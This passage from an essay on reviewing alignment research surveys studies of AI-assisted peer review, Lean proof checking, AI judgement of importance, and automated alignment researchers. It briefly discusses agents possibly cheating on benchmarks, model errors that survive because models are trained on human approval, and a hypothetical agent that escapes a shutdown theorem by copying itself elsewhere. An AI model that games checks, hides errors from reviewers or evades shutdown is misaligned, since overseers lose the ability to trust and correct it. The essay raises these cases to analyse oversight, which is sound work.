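Extra reviewing time is more likely to come from people outside the field. The founders want reviewers from neighbouring disciplines. An economist or statistician can often check a proof without knowing much about alignment, so a senior reviewer only has to judge its importance.

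Pay may also attract reviewers whom the ordinary system neglects. *Why pay evaluators (reviewers)?*, from the Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of economics and policy research, argues that academics often review to win favour with editors who may later judge their own papers. Researchers who aren't tenured professors have less to gain from this, and pay would attract more of them. A payment of $600 for ten hours could be very attractive to a capable independent researcher with no salary, though it might matter little to a well-paid researcher at an AI company.

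Some of the best reviewers can't take the money, including most staff at the UK's AI Security Institute and the US national laboratories, and many foreign students on US visas. The journal will let reviewers donate their fee to charity, though its founders admit that this is a much weaker incentive.

The journal could add one question to its payment form asking every reviewer what they would otherwise have done with the time. The answers would show whether the journal is adding hours of review or taking them from other work.

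## How much of the reviewing can AI do?

Good reviewers take a long time to recruit, even with pay, and some of the time they spend reviewing would otherwise go to research. An AI review takes minutes and can cost less than a dollar, so AI would help a lot if it could do even part of a senior reviewer's work. The evidence that it can varies widely between parts of that work. In the invented honesty experiment, an AI might notice that the test question was useless and help a human reviewer explain the problem to the author. Deciding whether the repaired result matters for future AI systems is much harder to hand over to an AI.

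### Finding errors that people can check

AI has become good at finding mistakes in proofs. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) tested AI on 26 mathematics and computer science papers with 29 known errors that had led to corrections or retractions. A single request to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from early 2026, found 16 of the errors. Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which uses the same model, found 26 of the errors. The tool divides a paper into sections, spends more computing time on the difficult ones, then merges the reports and searches the web to catch invented references.

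The test doesn't show how many false alarms the tool raised, and somebody has to check each possible error it reports. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that lists ten possible errors per run and has a one-in-ten chance of including the real one. After ten runs, a person would have to read about 100 possible errors to find it.

Google also offered earlier versions of the tool to authors before they submitted to ICML and to STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science. Of the 733 ICML authors who answered a survey, 35 percent said the tool had found a gap in their theory that took more than an hour to fix, and 31 percent ran new experiments because of it. But only 65 percent thought the feedback was mostly or entirely factual, and at STOC only 56 percent did. A newcomer might spend a week trying to fix a correct proof because of a false alarm that an experienced author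 could quickly dismiss.

The largest trial of AI reviews took place at AAAI, another big AI conference, in autumn 2025. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review. The reviews took less than a day in total and cost under $1 per paper. Biswas and colleagues call the model state of the art but don't name it, though OpenAI donated the computing. The model went through each paper five times, checking the story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in turn. It could run code to test a calculation and search the web for earlier work, and it criticised its own draft before finishing. It gave no score and didn't replace any human reviewer.

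Authors and committee members then rated the human and AI reviews. They preferred the AI reviews on six of nine measures, with the largest gap, 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2, for finding technical errors. But they also thought the AI reviews contained more technical errors and were more prone to nitpicking. Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, perhaps partly because the AI reviews didn't include scores that authors might resent.

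Committee members were less positive about the AI review's effect on their own decisions. Only 13.8 percent agreed that it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6 percent disagreed. About 47 percent thought it had raised something a human would have struggled to catch, while 49 percent thought it had missed something a human would probably have caught. Changing one evaluation in seven would be excellent value at this price if the changes were improvements, but the survey couldn't show whether they were.

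### Improving a human's review

At ICLR 2025, the AI commented on the reviews instead of the papers. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, randomly chose half of about 45,000 reviews for possible feedback. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, to look for vague criticisms, questions the paper had already answered and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers got the comments privately and could ignore them. Processing each review took about a minute and cost around 50 cents.

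Reviewers revised 27 percent of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback. In the control group, they revised 9 percent without prompting, so the feedback probably raised the revision rate by about 17 percentage points. Revised reviews grew by 80 words on average. Researchers who didn't know which version was which found the revised versions clearer and more informative.

Clearer reviews help authors, particularly newcomers who have no colleague to explain what "not novel" means. But revising a review takes time, and the system was not meant to suggest new criticisms. If a reviewer had missed the bad test question in the honesty experiment, the system would have helped them make their praise of the paper more specific.

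NeurIPS has designed a more direct test for its 2026 reviewers. For each paper, it randomly assigns a participating reviewer to work without AI, to chat freely with a model, or to chat with it under more structured guidance. Senior committee members then assess the reviews without knowing which method produced them. The published plan doesn't mention recording how long each review takes. For a field short of reviewer time, knowing whether AI saves time would be at least as useful as knowing whether it improves the reviews.

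### When a computer checks the proof

People can leave the checking of mathematical proofs entirely to a computer. In Lean, a language for writing proofs, an author states a theorem and every step of its proof in computer-readable form. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. The check is the same whether a professor, a volunteer or an AI wrote the proof.

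On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) in the newsletter Understanding AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to referee by reading. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities report that they certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, also confirmed it by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

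A proof like this leaves people much less to check. They still have to confirm that the formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof uses no extra assumptions. The hypothesis is a short statement that every zero of a certain function, apart from the well-understood ones at the negative even integers, has a real part of one half. Mathematicians have agreed for more than a century on what it means and why it matters.

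Alignment theorems don't have that advantage. Suppose a volunteer proves in Lean that a certain kind of agent never resists being shut down. The computer can confirm the proof, but a reviewer has to read the definition of "resist". If the definition covers only disabling the off switch, an agent that copies itself to another computer still satisfies the theorem. The volunteer's assumptions might also contradict one another, in which case Lean will accept a proof of anything from them. A theorem about an agent with unlimited computing power may also not apply to a language model.

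A reviewer could check these things in an hour or two, whereas checking a long proof might once have taken weeks. That saves a lot of time on theoretical work, but it doesn't help with reviewing the interpretability experiments that many newcomers prefer.

### Judging whether the work is new and important

Reviewers also have to check whether somebody has already done the work. AI can do this well, but the answer depends heavily on how people ask. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) took 40 research questions from conference papers that appeared after the models were trained. When asked for a yes or no, GPT-6 Astra, a leading OpenAI model of autumn 2026, correctly judged 98 percent of the questions unstudied. In ordinary answers, it said so plainly only 8 percent of the time. It usually conceded that the question was open but described related papers as having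 already done most of the research.

The five other systems Zyskind tested had the same problem to a lesser degree. When a model described a paper as nearly answering the question, the description was wrong in 34 of 43 cases. An easy remedy is to ask for a verdict first, check the closest papers separately, and build the answer from the results. This raised Astra's share of plain answers from 8 to 95 percent. A volunteer who doesn't know to do this could abandon a good idea, which is the opposite mistake from believing a chatbot's praise.

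New work can still be unimportant, and the evidence on whether AI can judge importance is more mixed. The most encouraging result comes from *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026), which gave GPT-5 Pro, a 2025 model, 45 of the Unjournal's economics and social science papers and the same instructions that human evaluators get. After adjustment for the number of human ratings per paper, the model's overall ratings had a correlation of 0.44 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.43 between two experts rating the same paper.

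So the model agreed with an expert about as well as another expert would, though with so few papers the true figures could be quite different. Agreement between experts is a low bar, since the correlation between two experts' ratings of how much a paper advances knowledge was only 0.18. The model also bunched its ratings towards the middle of the scale, which makes it less useful for picking out the best few papers.

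*How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (Lu, Luo and Yu, 2026) points the other way. The study had GPT-4o score 276 finance conference papers, then checked which were published in the top three finance journals within two years. Papers with higher scores for correctness and clarity were more likely to be published there. Scores for originality and significance did not predict publication, even after the model had read a guide telling referees to focus on importance. GPT-5, released in August 2025, showed the same split between correctness and importance. However, only about 18 of the papers were published in those journals, and a journal's choices are an imperfect measure of importance.

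Newer systems match conference decisions fairly well overall. *AppliedScientist* (2026) reports that an AI reviewer built on DeepSeek V4 Flash agreed with ICLR's decision on 76 percent of papers. But ICLR rejects most papers, so a system that rejected every one would also agree with most of its decisions. The decisions also depend on both correctness and importance, so the agreement rate doesn't show which of the two the system judged well.

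The closest evidence for alignment is *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton (2026). They asked ten AI safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, to score 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident that one was clearly better. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60 percent of the time, and most of the others were close to 50 percent, the rate expected from guessing.

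The human figure depends on discussion and on leaving out the hard cases. Before they talked, the researchers agreed only 53 percent of the time, according to Baig and colleagues, so one reviewer's first impression of a proposal barely predicted another's. Fable 5 had no discussion partner, and it also improved from 48 to 60 percent when it could reason for longer.

In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter objected to the comparison, and one of the study's authors agreed that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked to each other. Another commenter estimated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal and noted that the models couldn't search the web. The researchers and the models might both do better with more time and better tools.

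*rTaste* (Kanke, October 2026) tested later models in a different way. It asked six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, to read a recent paper, propose five small experiments and rank them. Other AI agents then ran all the experiments, and three models judged the results. The experiment a model ranked highest was judged the most valuable of its five 38 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a random pick. But the experiment it had listed first did about as well. Because AI models made all the judgements, the test would miss any blind spot they share.

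The evidence that AI can judge importance is much weaker than the evidence that it can find errors. But it's too early to conclude that AI can't judge importance, because none of these studies compares the newest models with experienced alignment researchers, and the human judges agree so little.

### Alignment research that comes with a score

One way to avoid the problem is to let AI work on questions where a benchmark, a standard test with a numerical score, defines success. Chen, Wen and Kirchner did this in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, using agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. They chose ten well-known failures, such as deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around a model's safety training. For each failure, five agents spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, trying them on a small language model and reading about one another's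 results.

Chen and colleagues took sensible precautions against cheating. The agents never saw the test questions, and another AI checked their code. The agents had to improve results on several benchmarks at once without making the model noticeably less capable. The best methods also did well on a benchmark the agents didn't know about, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety also proposed methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. The comparison favored the agents, since the people couldn't test and improve their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't help them.

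No senior reviewer had to read 150 proposals to find the good one. People had already done the difficult part by deciding what the benchmarks should measure. That decision matters because when the agents worked on only one benchmark, the gains didn't carry over to others. As in the invented honesty experiment, somebody also has to decide whether a method that works on a small model would work on a capable, deceptive one.

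### Would people notice if AI alignment research was wrong?

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that they often wouldn't. Their argument doesn't require the AI to sabotage anything. Following the alignment researcher Jan Leike, they distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can verify success, from fuzzy ones, where the criteria are unclear and reasonable experts may disagree. People can judge some fuzzy tasks reliably, such as whether a photograph shows a bus. People consistently misjudge other fuzzy tasks, and Bowkis and colleagues think these include many alignment tasks.

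They give several reasons why AI mistakes would be harder to catch than human ones. Developers train models partly on human approval, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that people don't notice. An AI may also make mistakes no human would, such as giving a secret test a file name that reveals its purpose to the model taking it. An AI can produce so much work that reviewers feel pressure to hurry, and some of its arguments may eventually be too difficult for anyone to follow.

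Even correct papers can add up to a false conclusion. Suppose ten AI-written papers suggest that a new model is safe, and each has a 20 percent chance of being misleading. The chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million if the papers are independent, but it could be 20 percent if they all depend on the same doubtful assumption. A reviewer who reads the papers one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them. Papers written by the same AI model are especially likely to share assumptions, because the model's training influences all of them.

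In most sciences, experiments eventually expose such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers can't rely on this, since people might discover the mistake only after releasing a dangerous system.

The optimistic reply is that much useful work doesn't depend on fallible judgement. Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues' warning and respond that they used an objective benchmark to test whether a fix works. They conclude that automating research on well-understood failures may be practical soon. This is a good answer for the failures they studied, where independent tests agreed, but it doesn't help with failures that nobody can measure yet. Choosing a benchmark is also itself a fuzzy task.

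Neither side wants to leave the hardest judgements to today's AI, so they are closer than they first appear. Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to improve it. One is to train AI on tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over to tasks they can't. To rely on that, researchers would need to understand how skills carry over, an approach Bowkis and colleagues credit to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The other is to break a hard judgement into easier ones, but some of these may still be too hard, and nobody has a good way to combine them when they share assumptions.

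They also suggest giving beginners AI help with questions that experts can judge but beginners can't, and seeing how close the beginners come to the experts' answers. This experiment would suit volunteer research well. A programme could run it on 50 old submissions that senior reviewers have already assessed. If beginners with AI came close, they could take over some of the reviewing.

### The Alignment Journal's desk check

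The Alignment Journal plans to use AI mainly to find problems that an editor can verify quickly. A tool would point the editor to mistakes such as a false statement, a faulty calculation or a failure to answer a standard objection. If the tool proves accurate, the journal may let it return flawed submissions before an editor sees them. Authors would get an explanation and could resubmit after confirming that they had considered the criticism and fixed any real problems.

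This is much easier on authors than an automatic rejection. A false alarm would delay an author but not deny them a review, and a newcomer would get a specific criticism within minutes instead of a form letter. The weak point is the confirmation, which an overconfident author will readily give. The journal also acknowledges that the process shifts work onto authors, which is fair only if the problems are real and serious.

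The reports may come from a commercial service called Refine, at about $30 each. That is small compared with the $3,000 the journal expects to spend on a typical paper, but the journal says it couldn't afford reports on large numbers of poor submissions. Reports on the interpretability workshop's 801 papers would have cost about $24,000. A person or a cheaper AI check would therefore quickly screen submissions first.

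Reviewers could also see an AI report, but only after submitting their own, so that it doesn't sway their first opinion. The journal's first priority, however, is an AI tool for finding reviewers. This could save more senior time than the desk check if it finds capable people in neighbouring fields whom the editors don't know. A bad suggestion does little harm, since the editor can ignore it.

### Does checking get cheaper faster than submissions grow?

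AI also makes papers easier to write. Jayaram and colleagues report that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS together received about 33,000 submissions in 2024 and an estimated 74,000 in 2026. They think AI is partly responsible but can't prove it. Lu and colleagues cite a journal of organisation studies where submissions rose 42 percent after ChatGPT's release. Its editors attribute nearly all of the increase to heavily AI-written manuscripts.

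The price of the AI reviews themselves is no obstacle. At AAAI's cost, reviewing all 74,000 would take less than $74,000. What matters is how much work the AI leaves for people:

senior hours needed = submissions × (hours spent checking + hours spent judging importance)

Suppose the two-hour review in the earlier invented example consists of 90 minutes of checking and 30 minutes of judging importance. If AI does the checking, the reviewer spends only ten minutes reading its error report before judging importance.

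| Case | Submissions | Senior time for each | Senior hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 400 | 2 hours | 800 |
| AI checks for errors | 400 | 40 minutes | 267 |
| The same, but submissions triple | 1,200 | 40 minutes | 800 |
| Submissions triple and AI screens out half | 1,200 | 40 minutes for 600 of them | 400 |

AI makes each review three times as fast, but if submissions triple, the gain is cancelled. Even if checking took no time, four times as many submissions would bring total reviewing time back to 800 hours. The interpretability workshop grew more than fivefold in two years.

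The better result in the last row may be temporary, because authors can run the same checks before they submit, as they did at ICML, and fewer papers will then fail. Papers will contain fewer mistakes, but reviewers will have to decide which of a growing number of competent papers matter, and AI has helped least with that part of the job so far.

Even weak AI judgement could help decide what to read first, much as MATS uses a language model to decide which applicants its mentors see. In *TASTE*, Fable 5 picked the better of two pieces 60 percent of the time. If a screen did as well and quality scores followed bell curves, a cut-off that passed 20 percent of the poor work would pass about 31 percent of the good. In the original example, with 400 submissions and 200 senior hours, reviewers would then find about seven good pieces instead of five. If the screen matched the human researchers'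 77 percent, reviewers would find about 12.

Two extra finds would be well worth a few hundred dollars, but AI screens may miss the same kind of work every time. In Kanke's study, models that ranked other models' experiments tended to prefer obvious next steps. They chose an unobvious experiment that went beyond the paper as their top pick less often than random selection would have. AI-written reviews at the interpretability workshop were also more favorable than human ones to heavily AI-written papers. A venue that relies on such a screen therefore has more reason to have senior reviewers read some randomly chosen rejected submissions.
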